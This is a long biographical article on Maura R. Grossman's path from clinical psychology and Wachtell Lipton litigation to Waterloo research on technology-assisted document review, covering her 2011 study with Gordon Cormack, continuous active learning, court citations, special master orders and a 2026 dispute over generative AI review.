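# Maura R. Grossman: from Wachtell Lipton litigator to Waterloo research professor

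## Psychology, law school and the years at Wachtell Lipton

Maura R. Grossman is a lawyer and clinical psychologist who is now a research professor of computer science at the University of Waterloo, in Ontario. Lawyers know her mainly for a 2011 paper she wrote with the Waterloo computer scientist Gordon Cormack. It showed that software trained on a human reviewer's decisions could find the relevant documents in a lawsuit better than people reading every document, and with far less effort. Specialists in information retrieval, the branch of computer science that deals with search, know her for the long series of experiments that followed. In her 2021 *Curriculum Vitae*, Grossman lists court decisions from the United States, Ireland, England and Australia that cite the paper. Several American judges have also appointed her as a special master to handle a defined and often technical part of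 a case. More recently she has worked, often with the former federal judge Paul Grimm, on what courts should do with evidence that AI may have produced.

Computing was Grossman's third field, after psychology and law. She spent more than a decade in psychology before going to law school, and ten years after starting law school she took up the subject she became known for.

### Psychology, 1980 to 1996

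Grossman earned a bachelor's degree from Brown University in 1980, with honors in psychology. At Adelphi University, on Long Island, she earned an MA in 1982 and a PhD in clinical and school psychology in 1984. She trained at North Shore University Hospital and Cornell University Medical College, with an internship in adult psychiatry in the last year of her doctorate and then a postdoctoral year in child and adolescent psychiatry. She earned a certificate in psychotherapy and psychoanalysis from New York University in 1990.

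She worked in New York City, moving steadily from treating patients toward running services. She was assistant director of Fordham University's counseling service in 1985–86 and then director of training at a mental health center in Queens. From 1988 she directed psychological services at Woodhull, a public hospital in Brooklyn. In 1991 she also became deputy director for clinical and preventive services at the Fordham-Tremont Community Mental Health Center in the Bronx. By Grossman's account, she left both posts in 1996 and ended the private practice she had kept alongside them. From 1991 to 1993 she was principal investigator on a federal substance-abuse prevention grant of $1 million a year, which funded a program called Project Step Ahead.

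In a 2025 interview with Girl Power Talk, *Advocacy in Algorithms*, Grossman explained why she left psychology. By the mid-1990s she was managing 12 mental health centers in the South Bronx, whose patients faced poverty, addiction and racial discrimination. She found the work meaningful but felt badly suited to it, because a therapist has to wait while people change at their own pace and she wanted to solve problems directly. Changes in American health care had also made therapy, in her words, "more limited and formulaic".

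### Georgetown, Wachtell and two sets of conflicting dates

She entered Georgetown University Law Center in Washington in 1996, intending to practice health law, but it bored her. She discovered that she liked litigation during a summer at a New York firm, which, judging by her CV, was Kirkland & Ellis in 1998. At Georgetown she was executive notes and comments editor of the *Georgetown Law Journal* and co-wrote its 1998 survey of the law on warrantless searches. She graduated magna cum laude in 1999 and that year joined Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, a New York firm best known for corporate mergers and acquisitions.

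Osgoode Hall Law School in Toronto, where Grossman teaches as an adjunct, dates her Georgetown degree to 1990 on its profile page, *Maura Grossman*. That cannot be right, because she was directing psychological services in Brooklyn in 1990, and her admission to the New York bar in 2000 fits a degree from 1999. She received her psychotherapy certificate in 1990, so somebody may have copied the wrong line.

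Sources differ on Grossman's titles at Wachtell. Li writes in *Maura Grossman*, a 2016 profile for the *ABA Journal*, that she became "of counsel" in 2006. Grossman's own CV lists her as a litigation associate (1999–2003 and 2004–2006), then "counsel" from 2007 to 2013 and "of counsel" from 2013 to 2016. Both titles belong to senior lawyers who are not partners, and journalists could easily treat them as one. In an interview with the New York bar's journal, published in *Women attorneys in tech* (Berman, 2019), Grossman recalled being "counsel" in late 2006, which supports the CV on the title but puts it slightly earlier. Most likely, she stopped being an associate around the start of 2007 and became "of counsel" six years later.

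Between her two spells as an associate at Wachtell, Grossman worked in 2003 as assistant general counsel at Altria Corporate Services, part of the tobacco group Altria. The "17 years" at Wachtell in her biographies therefore count from her first day to her last, including the time away. At the firm, she represented Fortune 100 companies and large financial institutions in civil suits and in criminal and regulatory investigations, according to Maura Grossman Law's *Maura R. Grossman, J.D., Ph.D*.

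### What changed when the records became electronic

In an American civil suit, each side may demand documents from the other. A party that receives a request must search its own records and hand over the responsive documents, meaning those the request covers. It may withhold anything privileged, such as confidential exchanges with its lawyers. When the records are electronic, this stage of a lawsuit or investigation is called e-discovery. Grossman (2011), in *Fundamentals of E-Discovery*, a set of slides for lawyers and judges in Nebraska, stressed that a party must suspend its routine deletion of files as soon as it reasonably expects litigation, even if nobody has yet sued. Later, a lawyer must sign each response, certifying that somebody made a reasonable inquiry.

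When records were on paper, a reasonable inquiry meant people opening boxes and reading. There was too much email for that to work. Withers (2006), in *Electronically Stored Information*, attributed most of the growth to copying, because sending a message reproduces it on the sender's machine, the recipient's, the mail servers and the backup tapes. People had also begun to type what they used to say on the telephone, so those conversations now left files. Deleting a file left it on the disk until something else overwrote it, and didn't affect the other copies. As a warning, Withers described a suit against the bank Morgan Stanley, which repeatedly missed deadlines as it searched through thousands of backup tapes in storerooms across the country. The judge told the jurors that they could assume the tapes held evidence against the bank.

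New provisions on electronic discovery in the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern civil suits in the federal courts, took effect on December 1, 2006. The committee responsible for the rules had first heard complaints about computer-based discovery ten years earlier, according to *E-Discovery Amendments to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure Go Into Effect*, a notice dated that day. Judges had already been ordering parties to produce electronic files, mostly by analogy with paper. The amendments gave "electronically stored information" the same standing as paper by naming it in Rule 34, which covers requests for documents. They also required the two sides to discuss such information when they planned discovery, and let the requesting side specify the form of the files. A party could object to searching sources that it could reach only at undue cost, such as old backup tapes, and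 the judge would then decide. Withers expected judges to manage discovery much more actively as a result.

The amendments did not say how to find the responsive documents. Grossman's slides include a calculation that shows why this mattered. If 100 contract attorneys each read 50 documents an hour, ten hours a day, seven days a week, they would need about 55 years to review a billion emails. At $100 an hour, the review would cost $2 billion. These figures exclude attachments. She assumed that a quarter of the emails had one attachment each, which would raise the total to nearly 69 years. Even if 99 percent of the collection were discarded first, the review would still take 29 weeks and cost $20 million. A billion was high but plausible, since the representative matters she listed for 2008 to 2010 included two of 10 to 15 terabytes each, or roughly 750 million to 1.1 billion pages.

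Most big firms could assign many people to the problem, but Wachtell had few associates per partner, a ratio law firms call "leverage". Grossman told Li that a matter there might have one or two associates on it, that the firm disliked sending review out to contract attorneys, and that its cases were typically prominent and urgent. Mistakes also carried a growing risk of sanctions. In a count by the law firm Gibson Dunn that Grossman showed her Nebraska audience, courts imposed sanctions in 62 of the 208 e-discovery decisions published in 2009, more than in all previous years together.

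### Becoming the specialist

Meyer Koplow, her mentor at Wachtell, expected e-discovery to become a large part of litigation and suggested that she take it up. She told Girl Power Talk that his advice was partly about job security, since a firm can always replace a generalist. In 2007 she joined a working group of the Sedona Conference, a think tank where judges and lawyers were drafting guidance on electronic records. She read what she could find, hired a tutor to teach her how computers worked and started going to computer science conferences. She didn't take a programming course until about 2018, well after she had become a professor of computer science. By the summer of 2008 she was lecturing New York State judges on e-discovery, and that fall she was teaching it to Wachtell's new associates.

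At the time, lawyers usually relied on keyword searches. They drew up a list of terms, ran it over the collection and read whatever came back. Judges had started to criticize how they did it. In *Victor Stanley v. Creative Pipe* (2008), Grimm, then a federal magistrate judge in Maryland, held that a company had lost its claim to privilege over 165 documents that its lawyers had handed over by mistake. He ruled this way partly because the lawyers had not tested their keywords or checked what the search let through.

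Testing a search requires a way to score it, and Grossman borrowed two measures from information retrieval. Recall is the share of all the responsive documents that a search finds. Precision is the share of the documents found that are in fact responsive. Suppose a company holds 100,000 documents, of which 1,000 are responsive, and its lawyers consider three ways of searching:

| Search | Documents found | Responsive among them | Recall | Precision |
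|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few specific terms | 500 | 400 | 40% | 80% |
| A long list of terms | 4,000 | 900 | 90% | 22.5% |
| No search: take everything | 100,000 | 1,000 | 100% | 1% |

Going from the short list to the long one adds 500 responsive documents and 3,000 useless ones that somebody has to read. This usually happens because a sensible searcher starts with the terms most likely to find responsive documents, so terms added later tend to bring in a larger share of useless ones. Grossman's slides illustrate the problem with a search for documents about the common cold. A list with "cough", "fever" and "congest" misses a document that mentions only a runny nose, while "congest" also fetches traffic reports and "virus" fetches memos about computers. This trade-off applies within a given method, and Grossman went looking for a method that was better at telling responsive documents from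 the rest. Such a method can find more of the responsive documents while returning a smaller share of useless ones.

Lawyers are poor judges of the recall of their own searches because it depends on documents that nobody has looked at, whereas they can judge precision by reading the results. In a 1985 study that Grossman often cited, David Blair and M. E. Maron examined a case with about 40,000 documents. The lawyers believed they had found 75 percent of the relevant ones, but they had found only about 20 percent. Her remedy was to draw random samples of 400 to 700 documents from the rejects as well as the hits. Even this gives only a rough estimate when responsive documents are rare. The narrow search in the table leaves 600 responsive documents among 99,500 rejects, so a sample of 500 would contain about three, but could easily contain one or six.

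In 2008, hoping to find tools her firm could use, she began taking part in the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where the US National Institute of Standards and Technology compares search methods on common tasks. She came across Cormack's work on spam filters there a year later. Together they developed a form of technology-assisted review (TAR), in which people judge some of the documents and software learns from those judgments to classify or rank the rest. TAR also went by other names, including "predictive coding" and "computer-assisted review", which caused enough confusion that Grossman and Cormack (2013) set out a common vocabulary for lawyers, judges and vendors in *The Grossman-Cormack Glossary of Technology Assisted Review*.

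Wachtell started using her method in 2010, before the paper came out and two years before an American court first endorsed the technique. Li reported that the firm had used it on more than 80 matters by 2016. That is about a dozen a year, which suggests that its use was routine, though the figure doesn't show how accurate the method was.

She left in June 2016 to become a professor at Waterloo. She told Li at the time that her professional reasons were a wish to take the research further, among people who thought about algorithms and data all day, and the limits a law firm imposed, especially through conflicts of interest and business considerations. She was blunter in 2025, when she told Girl Power Talk that it had stung never to be made a partner at Wachtell. She compared herself there to a hockey player on a baseball team, because her skills weren't the ones a mergers firm needed. She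 had also come to dislike conflict, and felt that much of her work amounted to moving money from one corporation to another. She thought she should have tried to become a judge. But the firm had paid her extremely well, and she said those earnings let her afford to live on a professor's salary.

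## Research with Gordon Cormack on computer-assisted document review

Cormack's spam filters scored incoming email by comparing it with messages that people had already marked. In 2009 he used the same kind of learning in a TREC exercise that simulated the search for documents in a lawsuit. Grossman knew him only by reputation, as a "spam guru". She told Li that the accuracy of Cormack's results struck her, so she approached Cormack and asked what was in the "secret sauce".

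Cormack wanted to see whether machine learning could match a result from the year before. H5, a San Francisco search company, had searched 6.9 million tobacco industry records for documents answering a mock request. It reached 62.4 percent recall with 81 percent precision by writing a great many narrow queries, and its staff read only 7,992 of the records.

### The 2011 paper

Nobody had measured how well people did the same task, so the software's good scores could not show that it was better than people. In *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, Grossman and Cormack (2011) compared the two using data TREC already had.

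In 2009 TREC gave the competing teams 836,165 emails and attachments from the collapsed energy company Enron, along with an invented complaint and seven requests for documents. The paper covers five of the requests, four taken by Cormack's team at Waterloo and one by H5. The Waterloo team first searched for documents and judged what they found. They fed those judgments to the filter and then read whatever it ranked highest, at about three seconds a document, returning to the search engine when they learned something new. The four requests took 118 hours in all, and somebody read every document the team submitted.

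The manual reviewers came from TREC's own scoring procedure, in which they had judged a sample of about 7,000 documents for each request. Law students reviewed the samples for two of the five requests, and lawyers from document-review companies reviewed the other three. Teams could appeal any judgment to a senior attorney, whose ruling was final, and unappealed judgments stood. Grossman and Cormack treated the resulting judgments as correct and scored both the manual and the computer-assisted reviews against them. Nobody had read the whole collection, so Grossman and Cormack used the sample to estimate how the manual reviewers would have done on all of it.

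| Subject of the request | Team using software | Manual reviewers | Recall, software / manual | Precision, software / manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Prepay" commodity deals | Waterloo | Law students | 77.8% / 75.6% | 91.2% / 5.0% |
| Deals under an accounting standard | Waterloo | Law students | 67.3% / 79.9% | 88.4% / 26.7% |
| Financial forecasts | Waterloo | Professionals | 86.5% / 25.2% | 69.2% / 12.5% |
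| Destroying or keeping documents | H5 | Professionals | 76.2% / 36.9% | 84.4% / 25.5% |
| Football and gambling | Waterloo | Professionals | 76.1% / 79.0% | 90.7% / 89.0% |
| Average | | | 76.7% / 59.3% | 84.7% / 31.7% |

The teams using software read an average of 1.9 percent of the collection. Their precision was higher than the manual reviewers' by far more than chance would explain. Their average recall was also higher, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the manual reviewers had higher recall on two requests. The phrase "more effective" in the title is therefore based mainly on precision.

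The 5 percent precision mostly reflects how rare the responsive documents were, rather than gross carelessness. The paper's figures imply that the collection held about 2,500 of them for the first request. Reviewers who wrongly accepted 4 percent of the other documents would have added more than 30,000 nonresponsive ones.

Grossman and Cormack also asked whether the documents that reviewers missed were borderline. For two requests, they examined 211 documents that the reviewers had rejected but that both the team and the senior attorney had accepted. They classed 65 percent as plain mistakes, including an email whose author expected to be "shredding" until 11 that morning. They attributed another 31 percent to misreading the guidelines and considered only 4 percent arguable. They classified the documents themselves, knowing how the attorney had ruled, so the 4 percent figure is probably low.

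Grossman and Cormack say in the paper that, of the eleven teams in TREC 2009, they used the two they thought most likely to show an advantage over manual review. They already knew that these teams had the best results on the five requests. The results held up after they adjusted their significance tests for this, but five requests from one collection are still a narrow base. Cormack was also scoring his own team's work, though against other people's judgments. The paper established that some software-assisted reviews can beat manual review, and Grossman and Cormack warn at the end that not all such reviews are equal.

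Grossman told Li that after 2011 vendors "started slapping TAR labels on everything" and cited the article whether or not their products resembled what she and Cormack had tested. The two processes in the paper had little in common, since H5 relied on hand-built queries and Waterloo on a learning filter. Their results did not show that a third product that worked differently from both would work as well.

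### How much was new

Li was too generous in writing that the paper "essentially created" the field of technology-assisted review, because Herbert Roitblat, Anne Kershaw and Patrick Oot had published a comparison of human and software review in 2010. They used documents from the Justice Department's examination of the merger of Verizon and MCI. Two teams of people and two companies using software classified the documents, and the researchers compared their choices with what had originally been handed over to the department. Recall was about the same for both methods, at 49 and 53 percent for the people and 46 and 53 percent for the software. The software had better precision, at 27 and 30 percent against 20 and 18 percent for the people.

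Grossman and Cormack considered this inconclusive because the original production was a questionable standard for comparison. When they rescored the two human teams against a senior lawyer's rulings, a combined measure of recall and precision rose from about 28 percent to about 67 percent. That increase is much larger than the difference between the human and software results.

Software that learned from a reader's judgments was not new either. Researchers preparing test collections for TREC in 2002 had repeatedly fed such judgments back into their search systems, and Cormack and Grossman later acknowledged that the technique was very similar to theirs. The 2011 paper added a direct comparison of people and software on the same requests and documents, using the same measure, and it was published where lawyers would read it. Grossman's website describes her work with Cormack in these narrower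 terms, as a direct test of the assumption that reading everything by hand is the most reliable method.

### Continuous active learning

The next question was which kind of TAR worked best. Grossman and Cormack's answer was continuous active learning (CAL), which they derived from Cormack's 2009 entry. In the version that Cormack and Grossman (2015), in *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, set out, a review goes like this:

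1. A person supplies one responsive document, or the text of the request serves as a made-up one.
2. The software picks 100 documents at random and provisionally treats them as not responsive. It needs examples of both kinds, and where responsive documents are rare, nearly all of the 100 will fit the label.
3. It learns which words separate the two groups, scores the collection and shows the person the document with the highest score.
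4. The person marks that document as responsive or not, and the software adds the judgment to its examples.
5. The software swaps the random documents for a new 100, relearns and presents the next batch. Batches start at one document and grow by about a tenth each round.
6. The person stops after finding enough responsive documents.

Lawyers only judge documents, though Li described them as "adjusting" the algorithm as they go. The last step, deciding when to stop, is the least exact. A reviewer can see responsive documents becoming scarce from one batch to the next, but must still weigh the cost of reading more against what they might find.

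Vendors were selling a different approach under the name "predictive coding". Their software trained on documents that someone had chosen at random or by searching, or on those that were hardest for it to classify. It then stopped training and sorted the rest of the collection. Cormack and Grossman (2014) compared these methods with CAL in a paper for SIGIR, the main academic conference on information retrieval. They used eight review tasks, four from TREC and four from actual legal matters, and a program simulated the human reviewer.

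CAL generally did better. One rival method, which trained on documents that were hard to classify, could match it at a chosen level of recall, but only if someone knew the ideal moment to stop training, which nobody does in a real case. Reviewers also waste less reading with CAL, because the documents they judge to train the software are the ones they would most want to read anyway. In the simulation, CAL needed between 6,000 and 11,000 judgments to reach 75 percent recall on the four requests that Cormack's team had handled in 2009.

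In their 2015 paper, Cormack and Grossman removed the settings that users previously had to adjust for each case. They did this partly because a lawyer searching a client's files for an opponent has little incentive to search well, and a method that leaves the lawyer fewer choices is harder to run badly. They tested the method on the four legal matters, 103 subject categories of Reuters news stories, and two older TREC collections with 50 topics each. With few exceptions, it equaled or beat the methods they compared it with, both on average and on individual topics. The individual results matter to a lawyer, who needs the method to work on a particular case.

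In the 2016 TREC evaluation, their fully automatic method scored 0.71, while two efforts in which people helped choose the documents scored 0.67 and 0.51. The score is the level at which recall and precision are equal. In *Automatic and Semi-Automatic Document Selection for Technology-Assisted Review*, Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest (2017) then examined how much other differences between the efforts might have confounded that result.

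### In court

Within a year, Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, cited the 2011 paper in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), when he described the goal of a review as higher recall and precision at a cost proportionate to the case. Winston & Strawn (2026) quotes his holding that computer-assisted review "should be seriously considered for use in large-data-volume cases". Grossman and Cormack had thanked Peck, Grimm and John Facciola, a magistrate judge in Washington, for comments on a draft of the paper. Facciola later wrote the foreword to their glossary of TAR terms and cited the glossary in an opinion about searching a Facebook account.

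Grossman and Cormack's *Selected Court Citations* reproduces passages from nine decisions, and the judges did not all read the paper the same way. Denise Cote, a federal judge in New York, summarized it fairly in 2014 when she noted that predictive coding had a better record than human review but that both methods missed many relevant documents. The same year Peggy Leen, a magistrate judge in Nevada, cited the paper to say that predictive coding was "far more accurate" than human review or keyword search. This goes too far, since the paper found no significant difference in average recall and did not separately test ordinary keyword searching. In 2012, Shira Scheindlin had cited the paper in suggesting that the FBI should have run search software to check its manual review.

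An Irish court followed in 2015, when Mr. Justice Fullam concluded in *Irish Bank Resolution Corporation v. Quinn* that predictive coding was at least as accurate as manual review in large collections, and probably more so. He credits Grossman and Cormack with one set of figures and then cites "a further study" from TREC 2009, which found average recall of 59.3 percent for people and 76.7 percent for TAR. Those are the averages in Grossman and Cormack's paper, so he seems to have counted one study twice. An English court quoted his passage in *Pyrrho Investments v. MWB Property* in February 2016, and an Australian court quoted *Quinn* that December, so both appear to have relied on his reading of the paper.

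### The argument over Rule 26(g)

Even after TAR was accepted, it was unclear what a lawyer had to do to show that a particular review was good enough. Karl Schieneman and Thomas Gricks argued in the *Federal Courts Law Review* that Rule 26(g), which requires the lawyer's signed certificate, obliged lawyers who used TAR to take specific steps, including statistical sampling to check the result. The case for strict checks is that an opponent never sees the rejected documents, and that when software trains only once, an error in the training documents can affect everything it sorts afterward. For the same reason, some parties wanted to see the other side's training set.

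Grossman and Cormack replied in the same journal in 2014. They wrote that disclosing the training set "offers false comfort to the requesting party". Peck quoted this in *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015) and added that the starting documents matter much less under CAL, since the software keeps learning. The 2015 experiments support him, as reviews that began from a search result, a random responsive document or the text of the request performed about equally well at high recall. However, none of this addresses the problem of a reviewer wrongly rejecting responsive documents, which seeing the first few examples would not expose either.

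Courts are still reluctant to let one side investigate the other's search without signs that something is missing. According to WilmerHale's *Old Rules, New Tools* (2026), a federal court in California took that position in June 2026 in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, applying the existing principles for TAR to generative AI. Whittaker's *AI-Assisted Disclosure* identifies the tool in that case as Relativity aiR.

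### The 2026 dispute over generative AI

Grossman and Cormack's latest dispute concerned the same tool. In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave released a working paper that compared two reviews of 45,004 documents from the opioid maker Mallinckrodt. Robinson (2026) describes both reviews in *Waterloo and Elevate researchers say Redgrave's aiR study compared two different tasks*. For the first, a Redgrave lawyer revised the instructions to aiR 43 times over about 18 hours, and the tool then labeled every document. For the second, Relativity's older active-learning software ranked the documents for a team of 24 contract reviewers, who spent 1,123 hours on the first 34,409 and read the remaining 10,595 separately.

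Another Redgrave lawyer then reviewed a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing either result and judged 73 responsive. The generative tool had identified 64 of them (87.7 percent recall) and the managed review 47 (64.4 percent). The tool's precision was lower, at 28.6 percent compared with 39.2 percent for the managed review.

Robert Keeling, the working paper's lead author, made the case for aiR in *Results Are In*, a post on Relativity's website. He pointed to a 98 percent cut in human hours and reported that only 1 percent of the documents aiR rejected were responsive, against 3 percent for the managed review. He conceded that aiR was less precise but argued that the extra reading was often worthwhile on high-stakes matters, because one missed document can change a case. He said the study was "not the final word" on generative AI review.

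Redgrave shared its data, and in October Cormack, Grossman and Pickens (2026) argued in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* that the two recall figures could not be compared. They have a commercial interest in the question. Grossman and Cormack hold US patents on active-learning methods for classifying documents, and Jeremy Pickens works for Elevate, a legal services company. Elevate's *Generative AI vs CAL® in eDiscovery* (2026) presents CAL, a registered trademark, as an alternative to generative AI. However, the three researchers built their tests on open-source software that a skeptic can run.

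Their main objection was that a document counted for the managed review only if a contract reviewer also marked it responsive, while no reviewer checked aiR's labels. Those reviewers rejected 34 percent of the documents that Redgrave's expert accepted, and no ranking software could have prevented that. Redgrave's paper had itself described the 64 percent as "not a property of the algorithm in isolation". Cormack and colleagues added that aiR's instructions may have matched the expert's idea of responsiveness better than the contract reviewers did. They also objected that the two results struck different balances between recall and precision, so neither was automatically better.

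They then tested both tools on the same task. When the contract reviewers made the decisions, recall was 64 percent with the older software and 59.5 percent with aiR. Using the software's classifications instead, recall was 97.2 percent with the older software and 88 percent with aiR.

The second comparison makes the older tool look better than it should, because the tool had selected 34,409 documents, more than three-quarters of the collection, and a selection that large will miss few relevant documents. Cormack and colleagues admit that using it this way would probably cost too much. Their better evidence comes from a variant of CAL that learns from a fixed sample, here 2,000 of the contract reviewers' judgments, and then classifies everything else. It roughly matched aiR at both settings they considered usable, and it let the user choose other balances of recall and precision.

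Cormack and colleagues' own method isn't clearly cheaper than aiR, though. At the pace of Redgrave's reviewers, 2,000 judgments would take about 65 hours, against 18 for writing aiR's instructions. The comparison also depends on the price of running aiR, and Relativity declined to give them the figures they needed. By one of their measures, aiR on its stricter setting also agreed with the expert more closely than their method did, with an overlap of 0.42 against 0.36.

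Cormack and colleagues acknowledge that their results come from one case, one team of reviewers and one set of instructions, which Redgrave keeps confidential. The documents are a small, non-random part of a collection of 1.4 million, and the opioid litigation has had so much publicity that the results may not apply to a lesser-known dispute. The sample contains only 73 responsive documents, so the margin of error puts aiR's recall anywhere from 78 to 94 percent.

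The expert's judgments were also less firm than the scores imply. Cameron, an analyst at Legal IT Insider, points out in *Gen AI TAR* that the expert changed ten of his calls to responsive after reading aiR's explanations, and that nobody tested whether similar explanations could have led him to reject a document he had accepted. Cameron found a more worrying result in the managed review's own quality check, which reported that the review had caught 100 percent of the responsive material. The check sampled only the documents that the team had set aside, so it could not detect responsive documents that reviewers had read and wrongly rejected. This is a strong example for those who wanted stricter validation under Rule 26(g), provided that the sample covers the reviewers' decisions as well as the software's. Redgrave has left its analysis of the manual review of the full collection for future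 work.

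## Waterloo, a law practice, court appointments and teaching

Grossman left Wachtell with two new jobs. She became a research professor in Waterloo's David R. Cheriton School of Computer Science and opened her own firm, Maura Grossman Law, which the ABA Journal's *E-discovery pioneer creates smart search for archive of VP candidate's emails* described as an e-discovery consultancy. The firm is in Buffalo, the nearest large city to Waterloo in New York, the only state where her 2021 CV shows a bar admission. She has since added several other posts:

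| Post | Start | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Research professor of computer science, Waterloo | 2016 | Current |
| Cross-appointment in public health sciences, Waterloo | After January 2021 | Current |
| Principal, Maura Grossman Law | 2016 | Current |
| Faculty affiliate, Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto | 2018 | Current |
| Adjunct professor, Osgoode Hall Law School | 2017 | Unclear |
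| Visiting professor, Duke University School of Law | Not known | Apparently ended |

It is unclear whether Grossman's Duke and Osgoode appointments are current, because her University of Waterloo profile, *Maura R. Grossman*, lists both as schools where she "has taught". Osgoode's directory and the Vector Institute's page about her still list her as an Osgoode adjunct. CIFAR, a Canadian research organization for which she co-directs a project on AI-generated evidence, has a biography, *Maura R. Grossman*, that lists Osgoode but not Duke. She may have kept the Osgoode title without currently teaching there.

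### Teaching and Women in Computer Science

Between 2010 and 2018, Grossman taught electronic discovery as an adjunct at Rutgers, Pace, Columbia and Georgetown. In 2017 she began teaching a graduate course called Artificial Intelligence: Law, Ethics and Policy, in which Osgoode law students and Waterloo computer science students attend joint seminars and work on projects in mixed teams. She explained in the University of Waterloo's *Maura Grossman named Director of Women in Computer Science* (2019) that she wanted the computer scientists to think about the effects of what they build and the lawyers to understand the technology better.

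She took up that directorship in January 2019, the second person to hold it. The school then had nearly 1,050 women undergraduate and graduate students, and her job was to run programs for them, raise money from companies and advocate for them within the school. Her term ended in 2020, according to her CV, though she stayed on the program's committee. She also held a C$90,000 federal grant in 2020–21 for a project called Girls Mean Business. A separate federal grant paid C$20,000 a year from 2017 to 2023 for her research on evaluating search methods.

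### What a special master does

A federal judge may appoint a special master when part of a case needs more time or technical knowledge than the judge can give it. The special master must be neutral and is paid by the parties, and the judge makes the final decisions. In her CV, Grossman lists 14 such appointments up to January 2021, seven of them in the federal court in Colorado, but one of the 14, in the Michael Cohen case, was never an appointment. She also lists ten engagements as an expert, a role that usually involves working for one side. These include litigation over the 2019 Ethiopian Airlines crash and over the chipmaker Qualcomm.

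Andrew Peck appointed her special master in July 2015, while she was still at Wachtell, in a suit between the mining companies Rio Tinto and Vale. Both sides were using TAR under a protocol they had negotiated. Peck had approved it in March but told them it was "somewhat vague and generic". He had been suggesting since January that they agree on Grossman as special master. Vale eventually asked for her, and Rio Tinto objected.

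In *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale, S.A. et al*, Peck (2015) called Grossman "one of the most knowledgeable lawyers (if not the most knowledgeable lawyer)" on TAR, based on her part in running TREC's legal exercises and her research with Cormack. Rio Tinto didn't dispute her qualifications, but objected that Vale had agreed too late and that appointing her would reopen settled questions. Peck agreed about the delay, but said that she could help with the remaining disputes and that he would not let anyone reargue the old ones.

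Rio Tinto also pointed out that one of Vale's lawyers had spoken to her three times about TAR. Peck replied that one conversation had arisen through the Sedona Conference and that in the others the lawyer had only asked where to find information. He added that her published views went against Vale on one issue in the case, the use of keywords to narrow a collection before TAR begins. He knew those views partly from speaking on panels with her, so his praise comes from a colleague in a small field as well as an informed judge.

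The appointment order gave her authority over disputes about TAR and set her pay at $850 an hour. She could speak privately with Peck about anything, but she could speak with one side alone only about scheduling, unless everyone consented. The parties had ten days to object to her rulings. Peck would overturn a procedural ruling only if it was clearly wrong or contrary to law, but he would decide objections about facts or law afresh. He told the parties that she would hold them to what was reasonable and proportionate rather than to the best practices she might follow at her own firm. By September she had issued a revised protocol for checking the results.

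### The Broiler Chicken order

Her best-known order came from *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litig.*, a Chicago case in which buyers accused chicken producers of fixing prices. Magistrate Judge Jeffrey Gilbert had appointed her to help with e-discovery disputes, according to the e-discovery company CloudNine (2018). The order of January 3, 2018 (Gilbert, 2018) carries both their names and covers the whole search.

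Each party first removed duplicates and system files. It could also drop an email if a later message in the same thread contained all of it. Then it chose between keywords and TAR. A party choosing TAR had to name its software and vendor and describe in general terms how it would train the system, which documents it would leave out and how it would check quality. The other side had seven days to raise concerns or suggest training examples, which the first party could refuse. The order did not require anyone to hand over a training set, which Grossman and Cormack had said in 2014 gave false comfort.

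Keyword searches required a longer negotiation. The party holding the documents proposed search terms, and its opponent had 12 days to suggest changes. The first party had eight days to support any objection, for instance by estimating how many useless documents a disputed term would add. Each side could propose more terms once, after seeing some of the documents. Parties could also use keywords to cut the collection before TAR, the practice Grossman disliked, but an opponent could ask to exempt the email of a limited number of people. Unresolved disputes went first to her and then to the court.

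The validation test began when a party thought it had found substantially all the responsive documents. It applied to fully manual reviews as well as to TAR. After a TAR review, the party divided its documents into three groups: those marked responsive, those a person had read and rejected, and those nobody had read because the software ranked them too low. It drew random samples of 500, 500 and 2,000 documents from these groups, in that order, and mixed them. A lawyer who knew the case judged all 3,000 without being told which group a document came from or how it had been marked. A fully manual review left no unread group, so the second sample grew to 2,500.

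The party then scaled each sample up to the size of its group. Suppose it had a million documents and the lawyer's judgments came out like this:

| Group | Documents in group | Responsive in sample | Estimated responsive documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked responsive | 100,000 | 450 of 500 | 90,000 |
| Read and rejected | 150,000 | 50 of 500 | 15,000 |
| Never read | 750,000 | 40 of 2,000 | 15,000 |

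The review found about 90,000 of 120,000 responsive documents, so its estimated recall is 75 percent. With sampling error alone, the true figure could be from about 71 to 79 percent. If the party had sampled only the unread documents, it would have counted 90,000 out of 105,000 and reported 86 percent. It also sampled the documents that human reviewers had rejected, so the estimate includes responsive documents they missed. The later quality check on the Mallinckrodt documents left out such a sample, which allowed it to produce a figure of 100 percent.

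Gilbert and Grossman described recall of 70 to 80 percent as consistent with an adequate review, but refused to make it a pass mark. The party had to give its opponent the lawyer's judgments and copies of any non-privileged responsive documents found in the samples. If many of these were important and new, the search had to continue even if recall was good. Lower recall could be acceptable if the missed documents were marginal or repetitive. This is sensible, because a search can have high recall and still miss the one memo that proves a conspiracy.

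However, the estimate is seriously limited because it covers only documents that survived the earlier keyword cut. If that cut had removed a fifth of the responsive documents, a score of 75 percent would mean that the party had found only 60 percent of the original total. The order states its assumption that the collection is complete.

Grossman already held patents on CAL when she worked on the order, which uses the phrase "TAR/CAL" throughout. That was a possible conflict of interest, although the order allowed each party to use any vendor's software or none.

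### The Michael Cohen case

On April 9, 2018, the FBI seized records from Cohen, then President Trump's personal lawyer. Someone had to remove privileged documents before prosecutors could read the rest, and the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York wanted a separate team of government lawyers to do it. In case the court preferred a special master, the office suggested three retired magistrate judges, but not Grossman, in a letter of April 18 (*Cohen v. United States*, 2018).

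Eight days later the prosecutors dropped their opposition to a special master and proposed a review by TAR. They recommended Frank Maas, one of the three retired judges, and Grossman to carry it out, according to the University of Waterloo's *Professor Maura Grossman's expertise in legal search sought* (2018). That same day Judge Kimba Wood appointed Barbara Jones, a former federal judge. Neither side had proposed Jones, according to Courthouse News' *Judge Tapped as Privilege Master in Cohen Case, Stormy Daniels Intervenes* (2018). Grossman's CV notes that the prosecution recommended her, but it lists the entry under "Special Master Appointments", where it doesn't belong because she wasn't appointed.

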